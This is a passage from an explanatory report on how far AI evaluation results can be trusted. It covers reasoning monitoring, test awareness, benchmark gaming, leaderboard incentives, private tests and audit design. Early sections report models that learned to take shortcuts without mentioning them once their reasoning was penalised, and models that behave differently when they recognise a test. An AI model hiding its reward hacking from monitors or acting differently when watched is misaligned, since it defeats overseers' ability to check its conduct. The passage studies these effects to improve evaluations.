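Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it took a shortcut, because models tend to mention shortcuts there. This check becomes less reliable if training gives the model a reason to stop mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

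The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During it, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the model had largely stopped taking shortcuts.

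If those features fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, the same amount of talk about shortcuts corresponded to about three times as many shortcuts at the end of the run as at the start (1.26/0.39 = 3.2). In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, such talk stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Kovařík and colleagues cite an earlier case at OpenAI in which a model penalized for deceptive reasoning learned to hide it and kept misbehaving.

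This is an example of Goodhart's law, even though the developer wasn't trying to game a result. Google could measure the damage because it could also examine the solutions, but readers of a system card usually have only the developer's summary. A report that a model's reasoning rarely mentions cheating is therefore stronger evidence if the developer also states that it didn't train the model on what the reasoning said. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The same caution applies to awareness rates, because training a model to stop mentioning tests would lower its published rate even if the model still recognized them.

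### More realistic tests and more informative reports

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to tell from real use, and current benchmarks could improve a lot in this respect. Three leading models in Li and colleagues' study classified most of the benchmark transcripts as tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario is, so adding background detail may not help much. As models improve, they can help write more realistic tests, but they also get better at spotting unrealistic ones. Kovařík and colleagues consider it an open question which of these abilities will grow faster.

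Comparing tests with behaviour in use avoids some of this problem. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI in which the developer takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. The conversation can still differ from real use because another model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that the model behind a transcript affected how much it seemed like a test, even after they replaced several of the latest messages. Real conversations also provide little evidence about rare harms. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, an evaluator needs about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

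Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outsiders usually lack this access. The adjustment can also damage the model. Qwen3-32B returned empty answers when Heidari and colleagues adjusted it too strongly. A result from a heavily adjusted model may therefore be weak evidence of how the version that customers use behaves.

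Li and colleagues recommend publishing measurements of a model's test awareness beside its test results. This takes little effort and helps readers see which results to trust least, but the measurements depend on how evaluators question the model. Questions that work well for one model can make another seem less aware than it is. The measurements also don't show how much the model's behaviour changed, so developers should report results separately for runs with and without signs of awareness.

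Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of its test runs. It mentions being tested in 40% of the runs and misbehaves in 0.5% of those, compared with 3% of the rest. The 3% is probably a better guide to behaviour in use than the overall 2%, though it may still be too low if the model recognized some of the other tests without saying so. A cautious reader could ignore what the model did in the runs where it mentioned a test. Had it not suspected a test, it might have behaved well in all of those runs, which would make its true rate on these tasks 1.8%, or misbehaved in all of them, which would make it 41.8%. Both extremes are unlikely, but a reader who sees only the published 2% can't tell how wide the range is.

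## Designing tests that do not punish honest developers

Readers can weaken a developer's reasons to game a test by promising to underweight its scores, but most readers can't keep that promise. The test's owner has more control, and can make the test harder to game or withhold the information a developer needs to game it well.

### A race for rank

Customers and journalists may care more about a model's rank on a leaderboard than its score. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyzes a setting in which developers know how good one another's models are and their rewards depend only on rank. Each developer chooses how much to spend on preparation that raises its score on the test but has no other use.

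Suppose the leader's model scores 80 without such preparation and the challenger's scores 78. An extra point costs either developer $10,000, and first place is worth $50,000 more than second. The challenger can overtake for just over $20,000, so it does. The leader responds by adding slightly more, and the two keep overtaking each other until the leader reaches 83, which costs it $30,000. The challenger would have to spend more than $50,000 to beat that, so it spends nothing. But the leader then has no reason to pay for a lead it would have anyway. Once it stops paying, the challenger can overtake it again.

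This race never settles because it has no *pure-strategy equilibrium*, a state in which every developer sticks to a fixed amount of preparation and none wants to change. Chen and colleagues work out the condition for such an equilibrium to exist: for every model below the top, overtaking the next model up must cost at least as much as the extra reward. If first place were worth only $15,000 more than second, the challenger would not try to overtake the leader, and neither would prepare.

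They also prove that if a leaderboard does settle, it ranks the models correctly and no developer games it. Suppose it settled with a weaker model above a stronger one. The stronger model needs less preparation to reach any given score, and this advantage doesn't shrink as the target rises. Its developer could therefore take the higher place with no more preparation than the weaker model's developer uses to hold it, so the ranking hadn't settled. Once the order is right, the developer in last place gains nothing from preparation and stops. The developer above it then has no place to defend and stops too, and so on up to the top.

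Chen and colleagues say that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium, but their proof is narrower. It covers only developers who each choose a fixed amount of preparation, and only leaderboards where overtaking a rival takes little enough effort. Developers can also randomize how much they prepare, as bidders do with their bids in an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid whether or not they win. *Gambling in contests with random initial law* (2014) notes that economists use such auctions to model technological competition.

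In the example, each developer would spend nothing 40% of the time. Otherwise, the leader would spend a random amount up to $30,000 and the challenger a random amount between $20,000 and $50,000. Overall, the challenger's weaker model would come first 42% of the time. If the leader is honest and the challenger knows that it never prepares for the test, the challenger can come first every time by spending a little over $20,000.

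Overtaking a rival takes the least gaming when scores are close, as on a saturated test or one so hard that every model does badly. The pressure to game also depends on how rewards vary with rank. If first place earns nearly everything, the pressure falls on developers near the top, and if the top ten share the reward, it falls on those near tenth place. If rewards decline gradually, nobody has much reason to overtake. A test owner can't control how much a rank is worth commercially, but it can avoid publishing a headline list of the top ten, which would add to the pressure.

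### Noisy scores and unknown rivals

The race is so unstable partly because the scores have no noise, so the smallest lead wins the whole reward. Suppose instead that the difference between the two scores has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. An extra point of preparation then raises a developer's chance of coming first by at most 20 percentage points. That increase is worth slightly less than the $10,000 the extra point costs, so neither developer games the test. The weaker model still comes first 16% of the time by chance, compared with 42% in the noiseless race.

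When readers estimated quality from a continuous score, a more precise test always helped them. When developers compete for rank, some imprecision can make the ranking more accurate, because it removes the large reward for a tiny lead. Raman and colleagues show more generally that when leaderboards reward win rates instead of strict ranks, a pure-strategy equilibrium exists if the returns to investment diminish quickly enough compared with the curvature of the win rate. The developers in their model invest in real ability, but the same mathematics applies to gaming.

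Chen and colleagues also assume that developers know their rivals' quality. *Contest Design with Threshold Objectives* (2021) describes contests in which players know only their own ability and the range of abilities they might face. These contests have a single symmetric equilibrium, in which more able players produce more. This ranks players correctly, but nearly everyone puts effort into competing. Uncertainty about rivals can therefore stop the cycling, but the gaming continues.

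### Giving every model the same training

In *tune-before-test*, the test owner gives every model the same practice before scoring it, so developers need more effort to overtake a competitor. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this method to correct MMLU comparisons. Chen and colleagues show that it can also discourage gaming if the owner announces it beforehand.

They tested the idea on five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, using Winogrande, a test in which models work out what a pronoun refers to. They treated a model's size as a stand-in for its quality and trained each model for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each. They then fitted curves to the scores to estimate how much extra training it would take to change the ranking. The estimate rose from 18 extra steps with no common training to 384,668 after 3,000 common steps.

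The increase comes from diminishing returns. Suppose each model's score depends on the logarithm of one plus its total number of training steps, and all models learn at the same rate. If a challenger with no previous training needs 18 steps to overtake, it has to raise the quantity inside the logarithm from 1 to 19. After 3,000 common steps, that quantity starts at 3,001 and still has to grow 19-fold, which takes about 54,000 extra steps. The estimate for Qwen is even higher, presumably because the larger models also learned more from each step.

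The owner needs only enough common training that moving up a place would take more preparation than it is worth to a developer. In the simplified calculation, 55 steps of common training are enough if a developer values a higher place at 1,000 steps of preparation. An owner rarely knows what a place is worth, but Chen and colleagues suggest estimating how much common training is needed from past score gaps and the training it took to close them.

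The estimate of 384,668 steps is a rough extrapolation, more than 100 times as many steps as anyone trained for. The models also came from one family and probably had similar preparation. Chen and colleagues found similar learning curves on eight other benchmarks, but that doesn't show how well the method works between rival developers with different histories.

A broader study supports the claim that equal training makes rankings more consistent. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks. Two models ranked in the same order on two benchmarks about 76% of the time when tested as released, and about 88% of the time after equal training on each benchmark. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

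Agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove the rankings are right, because it could also rise if training removed real differences in what models are good at. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a ranking of potential, meaning how well a model does after adaptation. They also tested only fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters.

Giving every model the same kind of training before a test can help a developer that hasn't prepared for it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* compares the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that various researchers had trained further. Those versions led by an average of 27 percentage points in their published results, but the lead nearly vanished after every model had received the same kind of preparation. One version, trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage,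 so the procedure doesn't make all models look alike.

The choice of practice examples can bring back some of the unfairness. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on which training set the researchers used. Their own method needs only one solved example. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers and is rewarded for matching its own most common answer. Changing the solved example moved accuracy by less than a point. An owner that must use a conventional training set could at least choose it before seeing which models it favors.

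Both methods still need the developer's help if the model is closed, and a developer might learn to build models that respond unusually well to the common training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method also makes it harder to distinguish what a model can already do from how well it adapts.

### Why hidden tasks encourage broad preparation

A test owner that can't train the models can instead make it harder for developers to know what to prepare for. Developers can still train on the test task when only the questions are hidden. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies tests that leave developers unsure which kinds of task will appear.

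For example, suppose customers need ten kinds of task equally, and a developer has 100 units of training effort to divide among them. A model's score on a task is ten times the square root of the effort spent on it. If the test's owner announces which four tasks it will test, the developer can put 25 units into each, and its model will score 50 on the test. The model will score zero on the other six tasks, so customers will get an average of 20. An honest developer that spreads its effort evenly will score about 32 on every task, and will rank below the first developer on the leaderboard.

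If the owner keeps the four tasks secret and the developer thinks all ten are equally likely, the developer's best strategy for the test is to put 10 units into each. Its test score falls from 50 to 32, but the average for customers rises from 20 to 32. A lower score on a private test may therefore go with a better model.

In this example, the developer prepares for the other six tasks because it thinks they might be on the test, even if the owner doesn't know they exist. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result for users when it omits some useful tasks, and that random selection can broaden what developers prepare for. But the effect depends on what developers believe. A developer that correctly guesses that the owner can test only four tasks will go back to specializing.

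The economists Ederer and colleagues (2018) study a similar way of encouraging people to spread their effort. An employer announces two possible weightings of performance measures and then picks one at random, so the employee has to do reasonably well under both. This can work better than any fully disclosed rule when the employee dislikes risk and knows better than the employer which tasks come easily.

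### How repeated tests leak information

A developer learns about a hidden test each time the owner uses it. Suppose F kinds of task matter to users, and the developer knows about all of them. It starts with beliefs about the test that match users' needs, and holds them as firmly as if they came from F observations. After seeing m tasks from the test, it gives that evidence a weight of m/(m + F) and its original beliefs a weight of F/(m + F).

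If the tasks on the test aren't typical of what users need, this learning draws the developer away from users' needs. Truong and colleagues prove that the resulting loss to users is at most

4B × m/(m + F)

Here B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. The loss compares the developer's model with the one that would serve users best, so it can't exceed B. When m is more than a third of F, the formula allows a loss larger than B, so it adds no useful limit.

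The proof is looser than necessary because one step bounds the gap between test and user averages separately for each of the two models, and allows each gap to be twice as large as it can be. Tightening that step changes the 4 to a 2, and the bound then stays useful until m reaches F. The table shows both versions for 1,000 kinds of task and scores from 0 to 100, so B is 100 points.

| Tasks revealed | Largest possible loss, published bound | Largest possible loss, tighter bound |
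|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 points | 2 points |
| 50 | 19 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 36 points | 18 points |
| 200 | 67 points | 33 points |
| 333 | 100 points | 50 points |
| 1,000 | No limit below 100 | No limit below 100 |

These are worst cases. In a simulation with 400 tasks drawn from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Truong and colleagues found losses of about 0.006 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, even after 200 rounds. Their simulated tasks shared eight underlying skills, and the owner could test four of them. The losses grew with the number of tasks revealed, as the theory predicts, but leakage may do far less harm than the formula allows.

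An owner that reveals fewer tasks also gets a noisier score. Suppose a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is then about 6.3 points for a test of ten tasks and about 1.9 for a test of 100. But the published bound lasts for 33 rounds at ten tasks a round, compared with three rounds at 100. The noise matters less for comparisons if every model takes the same tasks, since an unusually easy or hard selection affects them all.

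### Replacing the questions or changing the test

Many benchmark owners replace their questions regularly. LiveBench, for example, adds new ones every month from recent sources. This makes contamination harder, but if the mix of skills tested stays the same, developers can still learn it and train for it. Truong and colleagues therefore argue that owners should also add tasks that users need and the test has missed. Owners can find these through reports of failures in use or by checking which languages and skills the test covers.

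In their model, if an owner replaces a tenth of its task mix each round, old observations lose a tenth of their value each round. At ten tasks a round, the developer never has more than the equivalent of 100 useful observations. With 1,000 kinds of task, the published bound then levels off at 36 points instead of running out after 33 rounds. Replacing a fifth of the mix each round would lower it to 19 points.

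Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks to reveal per round, but it is too cautious for practical use. With 1,000 kinds of task, a tenth of the mix replaced each round and the same spread of 20 points, the formula gives an optimum of two tasks, which would leave the score with a standard error of 14 points. It counts the worst possible leak as certain and adds it to a squared error, so noise counts for very little. The formula is less useful for choosing a number of tasks than for showing that an owner can reveal more of a test if it can update the test faster.

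Updating is slow in practice. HELM, Stanford University's large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Truong and colleagues' simulation gave the worst results for benchmark owners that revealed many tasks and rarely changed them, which is how many public benchmarks work.

### When a private test gives a less accurate picture

Private tests can also widen the gap between scores and users' experience. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. AI models played the developers' strategy teams, the funders and the regulator. The researchers measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark best matched.

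Making every benchmark private shrank the gap on ten of the 13. In all ten runs, the gap widened on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The private versions weighted skills slightly differently from the public ones. The clinical benchmark mainly tested knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for reasoning, at which the simulated developers were better.

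Suppose a model scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning. If knowledge has a weight of 65%, the total is 57. If the private version weights the two skills equally, the same model gets 60, but doctors who use it notice no improvement.

The simulation is weak evidence against secrecy itself, because its private tests also included the change in weights. When the tests were private but the weights stayed the same, no benchmark's gap widened consistently. In runs where simple rules replaced the AI models, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently, and hardly any came from changes in what developers did. The simulation therefore doesn't really test whether uncertainty leads developers to prepare more broadly.

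The result also depends on whose satisfaction counts. When the researchers counted only the customers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between shrinking and widening. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast. One practical lesson is to run several models on both the public and private versions of a test and check whether the differences follow a pattern. If models with strong reasoning gain on the private version of a medical test, the owner may have changed what the test measures.

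### Who keeps the secret

Readers of a private test's results have to trust its owner. *The Benchmark Ceiling* points out that an owner can shape results by choosing which abilities to test, how much weight to give them and when to drop inconvenient questions. It predicts more attempts to influence these choices as the stakes rise. A developer that can no longer see the questions may find it worthwhile to fund the test, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, or to become an important customer of its owner. If only some developers can do this, readers again can't predict how much scores are inflated.

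*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, recommends keeping a test's content private, including the questions and answers, while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT, the US college admissions test. Its owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

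They rate several AI tests by this standard. HELM publishes both its design and its questions, so readers can check it but developers can train on it. The testing company Scale AI keeps the data for its SEAL leaderboards secret and describes the tasks only in broad terms, which protects the questions but means readers have to trust a commercial company. NIST's tests of face recognition come closer to the SAT. NIST has no competing product, and it runs every company's product under the same conditions and publishes detailed results. It withholds the test images from the companies, often even after testing is over.

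A test's owner can publish its design and still keep developers guessing about the tasks by publishing a broad list of the tasks that matter, with their weights, and drawing the actual test from it at random. Developers then know what they should be good at, but not which tasks will count this time. With a published list, developers won't prepare for tasks the owner hasn't thought of, but readers can check whether the list suits their needs.

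Test questions are harder to keep secret from AI developers than from students. A student remembers little of an exam, but the developer of a closed model can record every question. The test's owner should therefore treat questions as partly exposed after the first test of such a model, and reserve some that have never been sent to an outside server.

### Tests with a proctor

Wohnig and colleagues propose running AI tests more like supervised exams. In their design, called PeerBench, every model answers secret questions in the same sealed computing environment, which logs inputs and outputs. After each round, the organizers permanently retire a fixed share of the questions from scoring and may publish them for research. A developer caught training on leaked questions is disqualified.

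PeerBench also limits what the owner can do. Before a test, the people who write the questions publish a *hash* of them, a short code computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the questions, but changing even one letter changes the code. When some of the questions become public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody swapped them after seeing the results. A hash can't show that the questions were good, or that the owner didn't secretly give them to a favored developer.

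A sealed environment solves the problem of exposed questions only if the developer hands over a copy of its model or both sides trust whoever runs the computers. Developers guard their leading models closely, so many may refuse to share them. PeerBench exists only as a prototype, and Wohnig and colleagues intend it to supplement open benchmarks.

An owner can also select new questions unfairly. Wohnig and colleagues criticize Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, because its organizers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Suppose six equally good models each answer half of all candidate questions correctly, independently of one another. On the questions that remain after this filter, the five chosen models score zero and the sixth scores 50%. An owner that filters out easy questions should leave the models used for filtering out of the ranking or filter with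 models that nobody will compare.

### What secrecy doesn't fix

Users of Chatbot Arena constantly write new questions, but developers still entered many versions and withdrew all but the best. Singh and colleagues simulated a case in which a family of weaker models overtakes a stronger one this way. A leaderboard's owner can require developers to publish every entry. The owner can also score the winning version again on new votes and publish only the second score, which on average isn't inflated by the selection. This would remove the boost of about 20 points estimated earlier for the best of 27 equally good versions, while preserving any real advantage the best version has.

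The choice of opponents also affects the rankings on a leaderboard based on head-to-head contests. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines the effect of adding ten copies of whichever model most helps a particular competitor. One competitor rose from 19th place to fourth, although most gained between one and seven places. Even the ordinary inclusion of one developer's family of models could move other models by up to four places. A leaderboard's owner could set rules for which models to include before seeing their results, and check how much leaving out one family changes the ranking.

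### Matching the design to the weakness

| Weakness | Design that helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Developers may have trained on the questions | Private questions that the owner retires after use | Developers can still drill models on the same kind of task |
| Some models have had more practice at the task | Equal training before scoring | The owner needs to be able to train the models, and the ranking shows potential instead of performance as sold |
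| Developers neglect whatever the test leaves out | Random selection from a broad published list, with new tasks added as users report failures | Scores are noisier, and developers learn the pattern if the list rarely changes |
| Close rivals race for small leads | Equal training, or results that show ties and margins of error instead of strict ranks | Customers and the press may still reward first place |
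| Developers enter many versions | A public record of every entry, or a second score on new questions | Developers can still choose between versions privately on similar tests |
| Readers doubt the owner | A public design, hashes published in advance and an owner with no stake in the results | Readers still can't judge the live questions themselves |

The owner of a collection of tests can also measure how easily its ranking could be rigged before developers start competing on it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats the tests as voters and the models as candidates, and calculates the smallest share of tests a developer would have to train on to put its model first. If training on two of 40 tests is enough, the owner should add tests or change how it combines the scores before anyone relies on the ranking. If it takes 25, the owner can work on another weakness.

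## Auditors and penalties that make honest reports believable

Benchmark owners can hide their questions from developers, but developers run most of their own safety tests. Readers can believe those results without trusting the developer if an auditor would probably have exposed a lie and the penalty would have outweighed the gain from lying.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a false safety report is worth V to a developer, perhaps because it can release a model three months early. An auditor exposes the lie with probability p, in which case the developer loses V and also pays a penalty of L. On average, lying is worth

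(1 − p) × V − p × L

Honesty pays if this is zero or less, which means that

p × (V + L) ≥ V

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, use this condition for AI agents that report to one another, and it works just as well for companies. The table shows the condition for a lie worth $100 million.

| Penalty | Detection chance needed if an exposed developer loses its gain | Detection chance needed if it keeps its gain |
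|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 99% | No chance is high enough |
| $100 million | 50% | 100% |
| $900 million | 10% | 11% |
| $1.9 billion | 5% | 5.3% |

The last column applies when a developer is exposed late. A developer that has already sold the model for six months usually keeps the money, so the penalty alone has to outweigh the gain. With a $1 million fine, even a developer certain to be caught comes out $99 million ahead.

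Honest testing may also cost more than making up a result. If it costs $20 million more, the chance of detection needed with a $900 million penalty rises from 10% to 12%. Bańka and Chudziak include these costs, but their printed condition reverses them and would give 8%, whereas their payoff formulas give 12%.

The chance p is lower than the chance of an audit. If auditors check a fifth of all reports and spot half of the lies in them, p is 10%. If the regulator then acts on only half of those cases, p is 5%, and the penalty has to be $1.9 billion.

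Very large penalties are a poor substitute for good detection, because auditors sometimes accuse honest developers. Suppose auditors expose 10% of lies but also wrongly accuse 5% of honest developers. The penalty then has to reach $1.8 billion before honesty pays, and an honest developer loses $90 million on average. If auditors expose half of all lies with the same rate of false accusations, a penalty of $111 million is enough, and the honest developer's average loss falls to under $6 million.

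Bańka and Chudziak also ran a simulation in which one GPT-4.1 agent proposed trades and another approved or rejected them. Few bad trades got through, regardless of how often the second agent audited the first. But the second agent also rejected borderline proposals that came without checkable claims, so the result supports requiring such claims more than it supports using audits as a deterrent.

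### Fines in current law and loss of reputation

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits leading AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer gains $100 million from a lie and would lose that gain if caught, a $3 million fine deters the lie only when the chance of detection is at least about 97%.

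The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For a developer with revenue of $30 billion, 3% is $900 million, so a 10% chance of detection could be enough to deter a false report. But the Commission does not have to impose the maximum. The Act's provision on misleading information also covers what developers tell the Commission, not everything they tell the public.

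A $1 million fine barely deters a profitable lie about safety. The state laws may still help in other ways. A lawsuit can expose internal documents, and a developer that misleads its investors may face far larger claims under securities law.

Loss of reputation can cost a developer more than a fine. If the developer with $30 billion in revenue lost 3% of its sales for a year, it would lose revenue equal to the largest European fine. But exposure damages a reputation only if it surprises people. In the signal-jamming example, readers already subtract eight points from every score. If they learned that a developer had inflated its score by eight points, they would have no reason to think less of its model.

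Reputation therefore protects a claim best when readers take the claim at face value, and protects it little when everyone expects gaming. Reputation also matters less to a developer that is running out of money and needs one good result to raise more.

### Auditors whom the audited company chooses and pays

So far we have assumed that the auditor reports whatever it finds. In many industries the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose the client. Readers then have reason to discount the audit as well as the company's own report.

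In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Private auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and send their readings to the state regulator. The written rules seemed strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports.

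But each plant hired its own auditor, and the regulator rarely checked the results. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, about $480, for an audit. An honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so presumably many auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

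- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew that these *back-checks* could happen, but not where or when.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

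Near the end, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit on airborne particles, but only 41% of the back-checks did. The auditors had also put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant attracts less attention than one that seems spotless, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range.

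The next table combines all the pollutants.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Back-check readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

The bottom row follows from the other two if auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit. A clean audit raised a reader's confidence from 56% to only 66% under the old system, compared with 62% to 92% under the reformed one. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

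In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and those firms reported more truthfully under the reformed one. The improvement therefore came from changed incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, according to a survey about six months after the last audits. Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for large violations, and it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. The reform made detection more likely, and plants responded by polluting less because a serious penalty already existed.

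Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a randomly assigned auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. The package also didn't end false reporting. Auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of their particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

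An AI version would be harder to run. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas only a few developers build the leading AI models and only a few organisations can evaluate them. Back-checks also need a standard measurement that a second person can repeat. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that developers don't make standardized claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. Back-checks would work much better for a fixed test of whether a model can exploit software flaws than for a general judgement that the model is safe.

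Credit ratings show what can happen when the old incentives stay in place. Companies that issue bonds commonly pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who found that one agency had better information than it published: its internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. US reforms after the accounting scandals and the financial crisis restricted the other services that auditors and rating agencies could sell to their clients, but as of 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that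 had fundamentally changed their incentives.

### What a small chance of influence does to a report

A passing result loses much of its credibility when developers hide even a few failures, and an audit has the same weakness if developers can influence the auditor. Readers who need more certainty need a more independent auditor. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous and a regulator permits a release only if the chance of danger is below 1%. If developers can secretly turn one bad report in ten into a clean one, a model with a clean report still has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator has to reject every model, including the 90% that are safe.

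*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) shows that the loss can be larger when the party being judged also decides what the report will examine. Its example is a head of state who commissions a central bank report to attract investment, but the numbers apply equally well to an AI developer and a customer.

The customer initially thinks a model is as likely to be good as bad. It will use the model throughout the company if it is at least 75% sure that the model is good, run a small trial if it is between 25% and 75% sure, and refuse the model if it is less sure. Full use is worth twice as much to the developer as a trial. The developer designs an audit and publicly commissions it. Afterwards, with some probability, the developer can secretly dictate the verdict.

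| Chance that the audit is independent | Audit that the developer commissions | R² of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | One that is right three times in four | 0.25 |
| 67% | One that is always right unless the developer interferes | 0.5 |
| Slightly below 67% | One that reveals nothing | 0 |

When the chance of independence is two-thirds, all good models and a third of bad ones get a good verdict. A good verdict then makes the customer exactly 75% sure that the model is good, which is just enough for full use. If the chance of independence is slightly lower, no verdict can make the customer sure enough. The developer can then hope for a trial at most, which it would get without any audit. Since an informative audit could only lose it that trial, the developer commissions an uninformative one.

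The top row also shows that a completely trustworthy auditor may not help customers. The developer asks for a mediocre audit because customers will believe even a weak endorsement, and in this example they decide no better with the audit than without it. Some suspicion of the auditor forces the developer to commission a more demanding audit, which benefits customers.

A regulator can prevent the collapse by deciding what the audit must measure. If the regulator requires an audit that is always right unless the developer interferes, and the audit has a 60% chance of being independent, R² is still 0.43, and customers would run a trial after a good verdict and refuse after a bad one. Control over an audit's design can therefore matter as much as protection from later pressure.

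### How perfect audits can lead to weaker tests

Alonso and Câmara (2023), in *Organizing Data Analytics*, find a similar problem with measures against tampering. In their model, a manager wants headquarters to adopt an innovation. The manager designs a test, sees the result and may pay to falsify it. Headquarters may then conduct an audit, which reveals either what the test really found or nothing.

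In AI safety terms, suppose half of all models are safe and a regulator approves a model only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe. If every audit is conclusive, falsifying is pointless, but the developer can still design a test that every safe model and a quarter of the unsafe ones pass. A model that passes is then exactly 80% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves it. The test is so weak that the regulator does no better with it than without it.

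Suppose that a developer can freely falsify a failed result a quarter of the time and can't falsify it at all otherwise. When an audit is inconclusive, the regulator knows that a reported pass may be false. If the test is also weak, the chance that the model is safe falls below 80%, and the regulator rejects the pass. The developer can avoid those rejections by designing a test that catches every unsafe model.

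| Share of audits that are conclusive | Test that the developer designs | Unsafe models approved, out of 1,000 models tested |
|---|---|---|
| All | Passes a quarter of unsafe models | 125 |
| Five in six | Catches every unsafe model | 21 |
| Half | Catches every unsafe model | 63 |

The regulator approves all 500 safe models in each case. It does best when five in six audits are conclusive. If the share is higher than that but below 100%, the developer can rely on verified passes and goes back to the weak test.

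No real regulator could tune its audits this finely, and leaving gaps in an audit because of one model would be reckless. The model is more useful for showing what an audit has to cover. If the auditor checks only whether the developer reported its results accurately, the developer can comply by running tests that rarely find anything. Alonso and Câmara show that perfect auditing is best after all if the developer doesn't control the test's design.

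They also find that it helps to have one person design the test and another run it, even if both have the same bias. Someone who does both must pay for any tampering, and can save money by designing a test that seldom produces a result worth falsifying. A separate designer doesn't pay for tampering, so is willing to make the test more informative.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

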